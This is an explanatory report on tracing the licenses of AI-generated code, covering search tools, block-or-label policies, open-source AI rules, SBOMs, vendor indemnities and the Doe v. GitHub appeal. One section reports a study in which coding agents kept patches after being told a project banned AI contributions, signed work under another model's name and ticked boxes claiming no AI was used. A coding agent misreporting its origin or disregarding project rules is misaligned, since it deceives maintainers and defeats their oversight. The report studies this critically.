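CodeGenLink, a Copilot add-on for Visual Studio Code that Bifolco and colleagues released in 2025, searches the web instead of a fixed index. After Copilot generates code, CodeGenLink uses a language model with web access to find related pages, extracts the code from them and measures how similar it is to Copilot's. It discards pages that score below a threshold the user sets. For the remaining pages on GitHub, it looks up the project's license or reads its LICENSE file. For some other websites, it applies a known site-wide license, such as the Creative Commons license that covers Stack Overflow posts. Otherwise, it searches the page for license names.

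The web search was the weakest step. For 100 randomly chosen programming tasks, it returned 263 links, and the researchers judged only 14 of them, for 11 pieces of code, highly relevant. For another 101 tasks, 29 of 278 links were highly relevant, but the researchers had picked those tasks from their earlier study, choosing ones for which an assistant had already provided a relevant link.

Filtering removed most of the bad links. The table shows how many of the links that CodeGenLink displayed for the 101 tasks were correct.

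| Similarity threshold | Comparing text | Detecting cloned code |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 58% | 88% |
| 0.6 | 59% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 81% | 100% |

With text comparison and a loose threshold, about four in ten displayed links were false alarms. The perfect score in the last row is probably based on very few links, since there were only 29 highly relevant links to find. The researchers couldn't measure how many true sources CodeGenLink missed, because nobody has a set of generated code with known origins.

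CodeGenLink found a license for 240 of the 541 links in the two tests combined, and 223 of those licenses (93%) were correct. Many of the errors came from pages whose license covered the article but not the code in it. Most of the models in LiCoEval did much worse from memory, but the results aren't directly comparable because CodeGenLink's 93% measures whether it found the right license for the linked page. If the generated code came from somewhere else, that license may be irrelevant.

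### Searching the training data

If a model's developer publishes the training data, a tool can search the files the model learned from. A match there is stronger evidence than a match on the web, because it shows that the model had access to the code. BigCode released a tool with StarCoder that lets users search the training data for a piece of generated code. For StarCoder2, the published data includes each file's repository, version history and detected license, so a match can lead directly to a license name. But that name comes from the same labels that would probably misidentify the student's copy of Quake's `q_math.c` as MIT code.

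OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, traces generated text of any kind, not just code, back to training data. Gurioli and colleagues report that it can search 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds on average. It looks for the longest word-for-word matches, so it can miss copied code whose variables have been renamed.

The researchers tested three tools on a collection of 100,000 pieces of code from StarCoder2's training data. The tools were OLMoTrace, Winnowing, and the researchers' own two-step method, in which a small neural network picks the 100 most similar files and Winnowing then ranks them. The researchers cut out short fragments of the code, replaced some of the frequent words with random strings, and had each tool look for the original file. A tool scored 1 for a fragment if it ranked the right file first, ½ if it ranked it second, and so on. The table gives the average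 scores as percentages.

| Fragment length (tokens) | OLMoTrace | Winnowing | Two-step method |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 | 26.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| 30 | 39.2 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| 60 | 44.3 | 84.2 | 89.6 |
| 120 | 53.4 | 91.3 | 95.4 |
| 480 | 67.3 | 97.8 | 99.3 |

OLMoTrace did best on the shortest fragments, which rarely contained a renamed word. In longer fragments, the new names broke the text into short pieces that many files share. The comparison seems slightly unfair to OLMoTrace, since its figures are for altered fragments, while half the fragments behind the other figures were unaltered. But renaming made little difference to Winnowing, so this can't account for the 40-point gap at 60 tokens.

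All three methods did poorly on fragments of seven tokens, or about a line and a half of code. At 60 tokens, or about six lines, fingerprints usually led to the right file. However, the renaming was fairly mild, since only words that occurred at least three times in a fragment could be replaced, and each had a one-in-five chance. The researchers didn't test fragments with added, deleted or reordered lines.

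Every fragment also had a true source in the collection, so the scores measure how well a tool finds an existing source, but not how often it would suggest a convincing but false one for code that a model wrote independently. This error matters most to a programmer deciding whether to credit someone else for the code.

Outsiders can't use any of these methods if the developer keeps the training data secret, as most commercial developers do, although the developer could still search it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary doesn't let anyone look up a particular function.

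### Why a match can point to the wrong license

GitHub found that the repositories containing a match often had different and sometimes conflicting licenses. A programmer can't assume that the most convenient license or the strictest one is the right one, because code is often copied between GPL and MIT projects.

Dates don't reliably identify the original either. In 2022 GitHub planned to let users sort matches by date, but the oldest copy on GitHub may not be the original. The author may have published the code on another website years earlier, or uploaded it to GitHub only after somebody else had. The original may also have been deleted, or it may be in a private repository that a model's developer could search but the public index doesn't cover. In these cases a tool can find a copy, report its license correctly and still lead the programmer to the wrong author. CodeGenLink searches the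 web, so the page it finds may itself contain code from an AI assistant, and the tool can't determine which came first.

A license name also doesn't include the license notice, so the programmer still has to follow the link to find it. GitHub said its references show each repository's license, so a file whose header names a different license could be mislabeled.

A match between generated code and licensed code doesn't prove copying, since a model can write common code such as a FizzBuzz loop independently. Code that an agent copies from a file or web page it has opened is easier to trace, because a complete log of what it opened would identify the source without a code search. Saving the address and license of each outside file the agent used would solve much of the problem here, but not for code the model reproduces from its training data.

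### Is it better to block a match or label it?

If a tool blocks copied code, the user never receives it and has no license to comply with. Blocking suits a company that sells closed-source software and doesn't want to investigate every match. The programmer doesn't have to do anything, and some vendors offer legal protection only if blocking is on.

But blocking also removes code that the company could use legally by adding a notice, along with boilerplate that needs no notice. It hides the code's source too. GitHub argued that labeling helps because a programmer who sees the source can credit the author, learn from the project or install the original library instead of pasting in part of it. Installing the library is often best for everyone, since the license usually comes with it and the product gets the author's later bug fixes.

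Blocking also depends on how well the filter detects matches. Code that differs just enough from the original to pass the filter reaches the user without a label, and a programmer who knows the filter is on may wrongly assume that everything it lets through is original. Labeling misses the same code, but it doesn't imply that unlabeled code is original.

Labels only help if somebody acts on them, and a busy programmer can easily miss a line in a log file. They are also less useful for copyleft code in a closed product. A label alerts the company to the problem, but someone still has to remove the function by hand, whereas a filter would have kept it out automatically.

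A sensible policy would therefore label permissive code and block code whose license conflicts with the project. Copilot's setting doesn't offer this, because it treats all public code alike. Vaughan's workflow for Codex comes close. If the scanner finds a license conflict, the workflow stops the change or asks for a rewrite, and otherwise it lets the change through with an attribution report. This depends on the scanner identifying the right license, and if the same agent does the rewrite, it is unclear how different the new version has to be.

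## Who is responsible for missing licenses in a software supply chain?

Anyone who distributes copied code has to follow its license, even if the code reached them without a notice. Suppose an assistant gives a volunteer a 40-line function from an LGPL library, without the license or the author's name. She adds it to an MIT-licensed image library. A company builds that library into the closed-source software of a medical scanner, which it sells to a hospital.

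| | What they could find out about the function | What they vouch for | What a mistake may cost them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's vendor | Whether it was in the training data | Usually nothing, except to some paying customers | Legal costs, if it promised to cover them |
| Volunteer | Whether a code reference or snippet scanner reports a match | That she has the right to contribute it | Her time and reputation |
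| Image library | The same, if a reviewer runs a scan | Nothing, because the MIT License disclaims warranties | Volunteers' time to replace the function |
| Company | The same, but many license checks read only the library's label | Usually that it may sell the software | A rewrite, a settlement or a delayed sale |
| Hospital | What the company tells it | Nothing | Disruption if the product has to change |

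The vendor has the best chance of identifying the function, since it can search its training data. The company has the most to lose, but it sees only a library labeled as MIT-licensed. The function's author loses credit and has no contract with any of them.

### People copy code without its license too

*Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) measured copying between open-source projects using World of Code, an archive that tries to cover all public code. Its data ends in March 2024, before coding agents became common, so people probably did most of the copying.

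The researchers looked for identical files in different projects and treated the project that had the file first as the source. After excluding projects with the same owner, they had 1.79 billion pairs of projects that shared at least one file. They then compared the licenses in each pair. If a project had several licenses, they assumed the combination with the lowest risk. Even so, 55% of the pairs carried a high risk of breaking a license. Among the 212 million pairs that shared at least ten files, which suggests more deliberate copying, the figure was 39.4%.

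These percentages don't count proven violations. The researchers rated a pair as high risk whenever the source project had no license. In 35 million of the roughly 82 million high-risk pairs with ten or more shared files, neither project had one. Many of those projects may be coursework or hobby work whose authors would never object. The method also misses violations, because it rates copying from an MIT project into another licensed project as safe without checking whether the copier kept the notice.

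People don't seem to choose what code to copy mainly by its license. In the researchers' statistical model of which projects others copied from, programming language explained about nine times as much of the variation as license type alone did.

None of this shows whether assistants lose more licenses than people do, because the study counted pairs of projects that shared whole files, while the studies of assistants counted generated functions or suggestions. A person who copies a file knows where it came from, and the file often still has its header, but the volunteer in the example may not know that her function has a source.

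### What contributors certify

Many open-source projects ask contributors to vouch for their code through the Developer Certificate of Origin, or DCO. QEMU's *Code provenance*, the policy of a project that lets one computer imitate another, includes the full text. A contributor accepts it by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with a name and email address to each commit. This certifies that at least one of three things is true:

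- the contributor created the code, at least in part, and has the right to submit it under the license shown in the file;
- the code is based on earlier work that, to the best of the contributor's knowledge, has a suitable open-source license, and that license allows the submission;
- someone who certified one of these things gave the contributor the code directly, and the contributor hasn't changed it.

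The volunteer would probably rely on the first clause, since she asked for the function and may have edited it. But she has no right to submit LGPL code under the MIT License, and the first clause makes no allowance for what she knew. The second clause does make that allowance, but it covers contributions based on earlier work, and she isn't aware of any. The third clause doesn't fit because the assistant isn't a person and has certified nothing.

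The sign-off line also doesn't record which clause the contributor relied on or where the code came from. When a QEMU maintainer accepts a patch, they add their own sign-off to confirm that they checked for the contributor's. This process doesn't require anyone to trace the code itself.

If someone later recognizes a copied function, the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) still lets the project identify who submitted it and check that person's other contributions. This works reasonably well when contributors copied the code themselves, because they can often say where it came from, but a contributor who used an assistant may not know.

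### Bans and disclosure rules

The QEMU project concluded that contributors couldn't honestly sign the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) for AI-generated code. Contributors have to understand the code's copyright and license status, which is unsettled for an assistant's output, so QEMU's policy is to decline any contribution believed to contain such code. The 2025 proposal for the ban, *docs*, said contributors couldn't credibly claim that AI-generated code met the DCO's second or third clause.

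Two other operating system projects had already restricted AI-generated code in 2024. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. NetBSD told its developers to presume such code was "tainted", meaning its license status was in doubt, and to get written approval from the project's core team before adding it.

In late May 2026, Bonzini (2026) proposed in *docs/devel* that QEMU relax its ban. He argued that the risk of unintentional copying remained but that projects accepting AI-assisted code had not had serious legal trouble. He also thought careful review was not a practical way to catch copied code. His proposal therefore allowed AI mainly where the project could easily remove a mistake: tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. It is unclear whether QEMU adopted it.

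The 20-line limit reduces the damage from copied code more than it reduces the chance of copying. Both React's `is` and the nine-line `rangeCheck` from the Oracle case would fit within it. Another developer, Peter Maydell, objected that the proposal let individual maintainers approve larger contributions. He argued that if the aim was to limit how much code QEMU might have to remove, the limit should apply to the whole project. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might judge some code so specific to QEMU that an accidental copy was practically impossible. That test is reasonable for code that connects parts of QEMU, but it wouldn't help with a general-purpose algorithm.

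Many projects restrict AI for reasons unrelated to licenses. *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (Nelson, 2026) gives three reasons for the new rules in the main repository of the Rust programming language: polished work no longer shows that its author understood it, reviewers are short of time, and people waste that time by pasting text to and from a chatbot. *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026) describes a similar problem at QEMU, where one person filed 120 seemingly valid bug reports within minutes. Volunteers who struggle to read everything they receive are unlikely to trace the origin of each function.

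Bans are less common than these examples suggest. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 AI policies from popular open-source projects and found that 83.3% allowed or encouraged AI-assisted code and 14.9% forbade it. Some projects are still revising their policies. The firmware project Libreboot replaced its total ban with a policy of reducing AI-generated code while allowing exceptions, according to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026). The mapping program QGIS may adopt a strict ban, which nyalldawson proposed in *Add QEP428* after a discussion in September 2026.

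In Hora and colleagues' sample, 43.4% of the policies explicitly made the human contributor accountable. Red Hat, a large open-source software company, takes a similar view. *What should an AI policy actually govern?* (Brooks, 2026) puts human accountability ahead of banning particular tools. Holding the contributor accountable makes it clear whom to ask about a problem, but it gives that person no new information about where the code came from.

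The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding a sign-off, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The person who submits the code must review it, make sure it complies with the kernel's licensing rules and take full responsibility for it. Contributors also disclose the AI's help in an "Assisted-by" line, which originally named the agent and the model version.

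*coding-assistants* (Brauner, July 2026) proposed shortening this line to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models gave their makers free advertising and added little useful information. *Documentation*, a separate proposal that month, would have removed the requirement entirely. But the model's name could be useful for licensing. If researchers found that one model often reproduced GPL code, a project that had recorded model names could search for the affected commits instead of checking all of its AI-assisted code. Bonzini's proposal for QEMU doesn't require the model's name either, and it exempts autocomplete, the kind of assistance in which GitHub found its 41 recitations.

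Almost half of the policies that Hora and colleagues studied (48.8%) required contributors to disclose AI use. Of the details requested, 46% were descriptions of how the contributor used AI, 32.8% were the name of the agent, and 13% were how much AI contributed. The remaining 8% or so included any questions about the code's source. A reviewer can use a disclosure to decide which code to scan, but it rarely includes the license that applies.

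### Do coding agents follow project rules?

Policies like these work only if someone reads them, and a contributor who leaves the whole task to an agent may not. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents read and follow the rules themselves. They asked four agents to fix 106 real issues from 49 open-source projects with AI policies. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Codex with each of two GPT models.

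The researchers first tested the agents without help, and in another version quoted the relevant rule in an instructions file that the agents load automatically. When an unaided agent broke a rule, they later told it which one and asked it to fix the problem. The table shows the lowest and highest compliance rates among the four agents.

| Rule | No help | Rule quoted | After one correction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
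| Don't contribute AI-generated code | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |

Without help, agents opened the file with the relevant policy in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5%), not counting cases where it loaded automatically. But not reading the policy can't be the only reason they ignored bans, because Codex with GPT-5.5 kept its work in all 30 cases where it was told that the project banned AI contributions and asked to withdraw. Agents readily added a disclosure or ran a test but rarely gave up a finished patch.

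The results for bans partly reflect the design of the test. The user had asked for a fix, and the agent prepared one in an isolated copy of the project without sending it to anyone. In real use, a person might read the policy and decide not to submit the patch. The samples were also small, at about 30 runs for each agent and rule. Even so, the advice that projects need human review or an automated block to enforce their bans seems sound.

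Some disclosures were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude, and some agents ticked a box stating that no AI had been used. A false name is worse than a missing one if the project's maintainers later want to find code from a particular model. The researchers suggest that the software running the agent should fill in the name, since it already has that information.

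SWE-CC, an October 2026 benchmark, covers a much wider range of project rules. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) turned the contributor guidelines of 12 Python projects into 823 automatic checks and ran them on agents' solutions to 500 tasks. The agents broke an average of 43.1% of the applicable rules across four models and two agent programs.

That figure is weak evidence about licenses, because most of the rules cover documentation, coding style and testing. Only 37 concern AI-assisted contributions, such as Django's requirement to disclose AI tools. Agents followed these rules least often, 15% of the time with one agent program and 21% with the other. The researchers had told the agents where to find the guidelines, but the agents tried to open them in only 28.9% of runs. When all the rules were in a local file, compliance with the AI rules rose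 to 27% and 31%. Many of the automatic checks only approximate the written rules, so these percentages are less precise than they look.

Neither study tested whether an agent kept the license notice when it copied code from elsewhere. But if an agent doesn't open the project's contribution guide when told where it is, it probably won't search for a LICENSE file that nobody has mentioned.

### What a software bill of materials leaves out

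The scanner company may try to manage its obligations with a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a product. SBOM tools usually build this list from the packages a program declares, so in the example the SBOM would correctly list the image library and its MIT license but not the LGPL function inside it. SPDX, one of the main SBOM formats, can describe a single snippet, but only if someone already knows the snippet is there.

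People who copy code already create this gap. Jahanshahi and colleagues sampled 57,341 high-risk project pairs that shared at least ten files. The later project had declared the earlier one as a dependency at some point in only 1,396 pairs (2.43%). Someone who copies the files has little reason to install the package as well, so a license check based on declared packages would miss nearly all of these cases.

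Official SBOM guidance doesn't ensure that the licenses of code reproduced by AI assistants are recorded. The US government's 2021 minimum elements include a component's name, version and supplier but not its license. A draft update in August 2025 added a license field, and Germany's technical guideline also includes license information. But these fields describe components, and neither US version has a field for code written by AI.

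The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to draw up an SBOM. The SBOM must cover at least the top-level dependencies, meaning the components a product uses directly. Its purpose is to track security vulnerabilities, and the act doesn't require it to list licenses or identify AI-generated code. The European Commission can specify the SBOM's format and contents under the act, so later rules could require more.

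Even so, the act gives the company a reason to care about the function's origin, because it makes the company responsible for handling vulnerabilities in the scanner, including those in components from other suppliers. If the LGPL library's author fixes a security flaw in the original, the company won't know that its copy has the same flaw. The act largely exempts volunteers who publish open-source software without making money from it.

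### When someone audits the product

A company may discover the function only when another company wants to buy the business. The buyer typically asks the seller to list its open-source components and promise that the product doesn't use copyleft code in a way that would force the release of its source code. The buyer may also hire an auditor to scan the code. If the auditor uses a snippet scanner, the LGPL function may turn up years after the assistant wrote it, when the volunteer has moved on and the record of her session is gone.

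If someone finds a function before the sale that matches another author's code but lacks its license, the seller has to replace it, get the author's permission or show that the match is a coincidence. The buyer may hold back part of the price until that happens. If nobody finds the function before the sale, responsibility depends on how the seller's promise is worded. If the seller promised without qualification that the product contains no such code, the seller is responsible even if it didn't know about the function. If the promise covers only what the seller knew, the buyer may have to pay. Generated code makes that qualification more valuable to sellers, since they can truthfully say they know very little about where their code came from.

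A company can still be sued for violating a license after it releases a product. Jahanshahi and colleagues cite BusyBox, a GPL-licensed set of system tools whose developers sued several companies for shipping it without source code. Many of the cases settled, with the companies agreeing to release the code. The developers sued the companies that sold the products, regardless of who had originally put BusyBox into them.

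### What vendor indemnities cover

Some assistant vendors offer an indemnity, a promise to defend a customer against certain legal claims and pay the resulting costs. The table compares terms that three vendors published in 2023 and early 2024. These terms may have changed since then.

| Vendor | Who and what it covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Customers whose contract includes a legal defense, for claims over Copilot's suggestions | The public-code filter must be set to Block |
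| OpenAI | Enterprise and API customers, for claims over output | No cover if the customer ignored or disabled citation or filtering features, should have known the output was infringing, or caused the problem by changing or combining it |
| Anthropic | Commercial customers, for claims over authorized use of its models and their output | No cover if the customer should have known the use was infringing, or caused the problem by changing or combining the output |

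GitHub's condition for protection is the easiest to check, because an administrator can see whether the filter that blocks matches to public code is on. But a company that chooses Allow could lose its protection even if it follows the license of every match. The condition works less well for newer products, since Copilot's cloud agent may keep code that matches even when the company has chosen Block.

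The exclusions for changed or combined output could matter a great deal in programming, because developers routinely edit generated code and nearly always combine it with other code. A vendor would have a weak case for applying these exclusions if the assistant had reproduced the whole function and the customer had only renamed a variable. But if the claim is that a closed-source product broke the LGPL by including the function, the vendor could argue that the combination caused the problem.

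An indemnity also covers only the vendor's own customers. If the volunteer used a free plan, she probably has no protection. The scanner company isn't protected for this function even if it pays for the same assistant, because the function came from the image library and not from the company's own use of the assistant. The company would have to pay for its legal defense and for rewriting the function, and the hospital would expect the company to provide any new software the scanner needed.

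## Is it unlawful for an assistant to leave out the license?

In the United States, the answer depends on which law the code's author relies on. Leaving out a license raises four legal questions, and in the best-known lawsuit about it, *Doe v. GitHub*, an appeals court has ruled on only one of them.

| Legal question | What the author has to show | Position in *Doe v. GitHub* |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone remove the notice? | Intentional removal, by someone with reason to know it would help or hide infringement | Dismissed, and the dismissal upheld on appeal |
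| Does the output infringe copyright? | The output copies protected parts of the code without permission | The programmers didn't claim this |
| Did someone break a contract? | The defendant agreed to terms and broke them | Two claims remain |
| Was copying the code for training lawful? | An unauthorized copy that isn't fair use | The programmers didn't claim infringement |

### The 2022 complaint

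In November 2022, programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI in a federal court in California. They had published code on GitHub under open-source licenses, and they expected Copilot and Codex to reproduce it without the attribution those licenses require. They sued anonymously because they feared for their safety, according to Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (2024).

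Their main claim relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law aimed largely at online piracy. The section, as quoted by the law firm Venable (2024), forbids people to "intentionally remove or alter any copyright management information" without permission. Copyright management information (CMI) includes the author's name, the copyright notice and the terms of use, so a license header counts. The section also forbids distributing copies of a work knowing that someone has removed its CMI. For either violation, the defendant must also have known, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the removal, alteration or distribution would cause, help or hide an infringement.

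This route had advantages over an ordinary infringement claim. The owner of an American work has to register the copyright before suing for infringement, which few open-source programmers do, but courts have generally not required registration for claims under section 1202. Fair use is a defense to infringement but may not be a defense to removing CMI. The damages are also larger, at $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. The plaintiffs assumed that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users received one offending output, and counted three violations per output, for the missing name, notice and license terms.

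1,200,000 × 3 × $2,500 = $9 billion

The estimate of one offending output per user has some basis, since GitHub's own trial found one recitation for every ten weeks of use. But all of those recitations were of widely copied code, so it would often be hard to say whose notice was missing. The estimate also holds only if every output met the intent requirement.

### The identical-copy requirement

In May 2023 the district judge, Jon Tigar, let the programmers seek an injunction because Copilot might well reproduce their code in the future. Skadden explains that he didn't let them seek damages because they hadn't shown that Copilot had already reproduced it. They responded with examples of their own code in Copilot's output.

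The amended complaint alleged that the output was often verbatim but "even more often it is a modification", meaning either a near-identical copy with trivial changes or a version that recreated the same algorithm. Recreating an algorithm was a weak basis for the claim, since copyright doesn't protect algorithms.

Tigar dismissed the claim in January 2024 because he read section 1202(b) as requiring an identical copy, although the word "identical" isn't in the section. Some district courts had adopted this requirement so they could distinguish a copy stripped of its notice from a new work that merely resembles an old one. The programmers amended the claim again, and Tigar dismissed it for good later that year. According to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*, he agreed that they hadn't identified a "single example of Copilot producing an identical copy of any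 work".

Other judges had rejected the requirement, so Tigar allowed an immediate appeal on that question. Venable describes the question as one of the first about AI that a trial court had sent to an appeals court in the middle of a case.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

Miller and Robertson (2026) reported in *Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies face skeptical* that the appeals judges seemed unconvinced by the developers at the February 2026 hearing. On September 16 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their copyright claim.

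The programmers did win one point, on standing, which requires an injury real enough to bring to court. GitHub and the other companies had argued that the programmers had no such injury, but the panel found that they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of one. Programmers who fear that an assistant will reproduce their code may therefore be able to sue in the Ninth Circuit before they catch it doing so, if they have a valid claim.

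The panel then held that this claim wasn't valid, because a person can only remove a notice from something that has one. By the programmers' account, Copilot predicts the most likely continuation of the user's code from patterns in its training data. In the panel's view, it creates a new work that never contained CMI rather than removing CMI from an existing copy. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) quotes the rule that plaintiffs must allege that the defendants removed or altered CMI "from copies of existing protected works". It isn't enough that a similar or derivative work lacks the notice. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had filed a brief supporting GitHub.

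Tigar's test was how closely the output matched the original, while the panel's was whether anyone had removed the notice. The companies had pressed for this change and called the argument over identical copies a straw man.

The new test could make claims harder for some authors to prove and easier for others. Under Tigar's rule, a programmer who caught Copilot reproducing a whole file exactly might have had a case. Under the panel's rule, an exact match isn't enough by itself, although CCIA acknowledges that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal. But under the panel's rule, someone who deletes a header and then edits the code could be liable even though the result is no longer identical.

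### Is an "essentially verbatim" copy a new work?

At this stage a court has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. The complaint included examples of Copilot producing "essentially verbatim" copies of the programmers' code, so the ruling covers cases where Copilot repeats existing code almost exactly, and it sounds odd to call the result a new work.

The panel treated Copilot like a person who types out a function from memory. That person may well have infringed copyright, but however good their memory is, they haven't removed copyright management information (CMI), as they would have if they had downloaded a file and deleted its header. The comparison fits how regurgitation works, because the model has no source file open when it writes the function.

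Photocopying is a harder comparison. If someone covers the copyright notice on a page and photocopies the rest, the new sheet never carried the notice either. Most people would still say the person removed the notice, because that person had it in front of them and chose to leave it out. A vendor that trained its model to write memorized functions but omit their headers would be in a similar position. Nothing in the ruling suggests that GitHub did this.

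Even some supporters of a narrow reading would protect authors against close copies. Authors Alliance (2025), a nonprofit that represents authors who want their work to be widely available, argued that section 1202(b) should apply to exact copies and large excerpts but not to new adaptations. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026), a note in the Stanford Law Review, defends the identical-copy rule for generative AI and would keep liability for exact matches. Neither approach would cover modified code, which made up most of the output the programmers complained about. But both leave more room than the panel did for a claim over a file that a model reproduces word for word.

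The reasoning also fits agents less well. If an agent copies a whole GPL file into a new project but drops the header, the new copy lacks a notice that was in the original. If the agent takes one function from the middle of the file, it's less clear that anything was removed, since the header was never part of the copied text. In both cases the code's author would still have to show that somebody acted intentionally. The vendor wasn't involved in that particular task, and the user may never have seen the file.

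### Arguments for and against the ruling

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that Congress wrote section 1202 to stop people from removing information, not to give authors a new right to be credited. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026), EFF therefore welcomed the decision as a win for internet users and programmers.

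Supporters also worried about the effects of the opposite result. Mealey's *Microsoft, GitHub Respond To Coders' AI Appeal; Amici Warn Of 'Super-Copyright'* (2025) reports that Microsoft and GitHub predicted "staggering" consequences if the law covered works that merely resemble a copyrighted one. CCIA (2025) pointed out that generative AI services handle hundreds of millions of queries a day, and that people who share memes or edit pictures may also remove CMI.

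The worry about memes is overdone, because someone sharing a meme would also need reason to know that the removal would help or hide an infringement. But the damages are a problem, because they would depend mostly on how popular the assistant was and very little on how much the author lost. If an assistant gave one function to 10,000 users and a court counted each delivery as a violation, the minimum award would be $25 million. In an ordinary infringement case, statutory damages for one work can't exceed $150,000, even if the defendant copied it deliberately.

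In the *Appellants' Reply Brief* (Joseph Saveri Law Firm, 2025), the programmers denied seeking a general right of attribution. They said they only wanted to enforce the existing ban on removing CMI from existing works. The Authors Guild and several publishers' associations also filed a brief in the appeal. Publishers have reason to dislike a rule that requires an identical copy, since a pirate could escape it by changing a few words. The panel's test avoids that problem, at least when there is evidence that the pirate deleted something.

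The better objection is that leaving out the license defeats the law's purpose. Bersh explains that Congress wanted people on the internet to know the terms that came with a work, and the next user doesn't learn them whether an assistant omits the license or a pirate deletes it. That is a good reason to change the law, but the section as written punishes removal, and the panel's reading fits that wording better than the programmers' reading does.

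### Notices removed before training

The programmers' other theory, the "input" theory, fits the technical evidence better. Under it, the companies removed CMI when they prepared the training data. OpenCoder's builders did this, and it is plainly removal from an existing copy. Nobody outside GitHub and OpenAI knows whether those companies did the same.

The Ninth Circuit refused to consider this theory because the programmers had forfeited it. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, they hadn't given the court enough notice that they wanted to pursue it. The panel never decided whether removing notices for training is lawful, so CCIA's headline that the ruling "saves AI Training" claims too much.

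Other judges are now considering that question. In a lawsuit by music publishers over song lyrics, Judge Eumi Lee found it plausible that Anthropic had chosen training algorithms that removed CMI, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that one day after the GitHub ruling, Anthropic told Lee the ruling supported throwing out the publishers' claim. The publishers read the ruling differently. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases, reports that Lee questioned both sides for nearly five hours in October. She doesn't appear to have ruled by the start of December 2026.

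In New York, the publisher Ziff Davis has a similar claim against OpenAI. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) reports that in December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed a claim for intentional removal of CMI to go ahead. The Ninth Circuit's ruling isn't binding in New York.

These claims can still fail. In August 2026, Judge Charles Breyer dismissed an artist's suit accusing Meta of stripping copyright information from 3D models that it used for training, according to MLex's *Meta wins dismissal of AI training copyright suit, but amendment permitted* (2026). Breyer found that the artist hadn't plausibly alleged that Meta removed the information intentionally or sent the models outside the company. He gave the artist 21 days to amend the complaint.

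The OpenCoder team would have trouble denying that they removed notices intentionally, but their published reasons had nothing to do with hiding infringement. An author who sued would still have to show that the team had reasonable grounds to know that deleting the notices would make infringement easier to commit or harder to detect. That might depend on how often the model reproduces code and whether the team knew this.

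### Copyright infringement and the developer who ships the code

If an assistant reproduces a substantial, original piece of GPL code without permission, the obvious claim is ordinary copyright infringement. EFF (2025) noted that the programmers who sued GitHub didn't make that claim and relied on section 1202 instead. The appeals ruling therefore doesn't make it lawful to copy code through an assistant.

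An infringement claim would have to address the usual questions about short and functional code, fair use, and who made the copy. PayAuthors reports that in the music case, Anthropic argues that its users, not the company, are responsible for any lyrics in Claude's output, because they provide the deliberate act that copyright law requires. This argument seems reasonable when someone asks for the words of a particular song. It is harder to accept when a programmer asks for a way to transpose a matrix and gets Tim Davis's code, because the programmer didn't choose to copy anything.

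A developer who ships the code is in a weaker position than the vendor in one respect. Distributing somebody else's work is infringement in the United States even if the distributor doesn't know about the copying, though ignorance can lower the damages. The volunteer who put an unlabeled LGPL function into her image library could infringe, and so could the company that sold it inside a medical scanner.

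Section 1202 is much less of a threat to companies that sell products containing the code, because it requires knowledge. Suppose a company later learns from a snippet scanner where a function came from, and keeps selling the product without a notice. It now knows that the notice is missing. But if the assistant wrote the function from memory, the company may still not be distributing code from which anyone *removed* a notice under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, so the function's author would do better to sue for infringement.

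### The contract claims

Two contract claims against the companies are still pending, one based on the open-source licenses and the other on GitHub's terms of service. Neither was part of the appeal, and there has been no reported decision on the merits of either.

A license can be a contract as well as a permission. In *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017), a federal judge in California let the owner of a GPL-licensed program sue a software company for breach of contract. In *Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio*, a nonprofit that had bought Vizio televisions sued for the source code of the GPL software in them. Federal law overrides state-law claims that merely duplicate copyright, but a promise to provide source code goes beyond the rights that copyright law gives, so a federal judge sent the case back to state court in 2022. A promise to include an author's name might pass the same test, since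 American copyright law gives most authors no right to be named.

The contract claims also don't require proof that anyone removed a notice, which was the difficulty that defeated the claim under section 1202. The programmers only have to prove that the license required a notice and that the companies didn't provide it.

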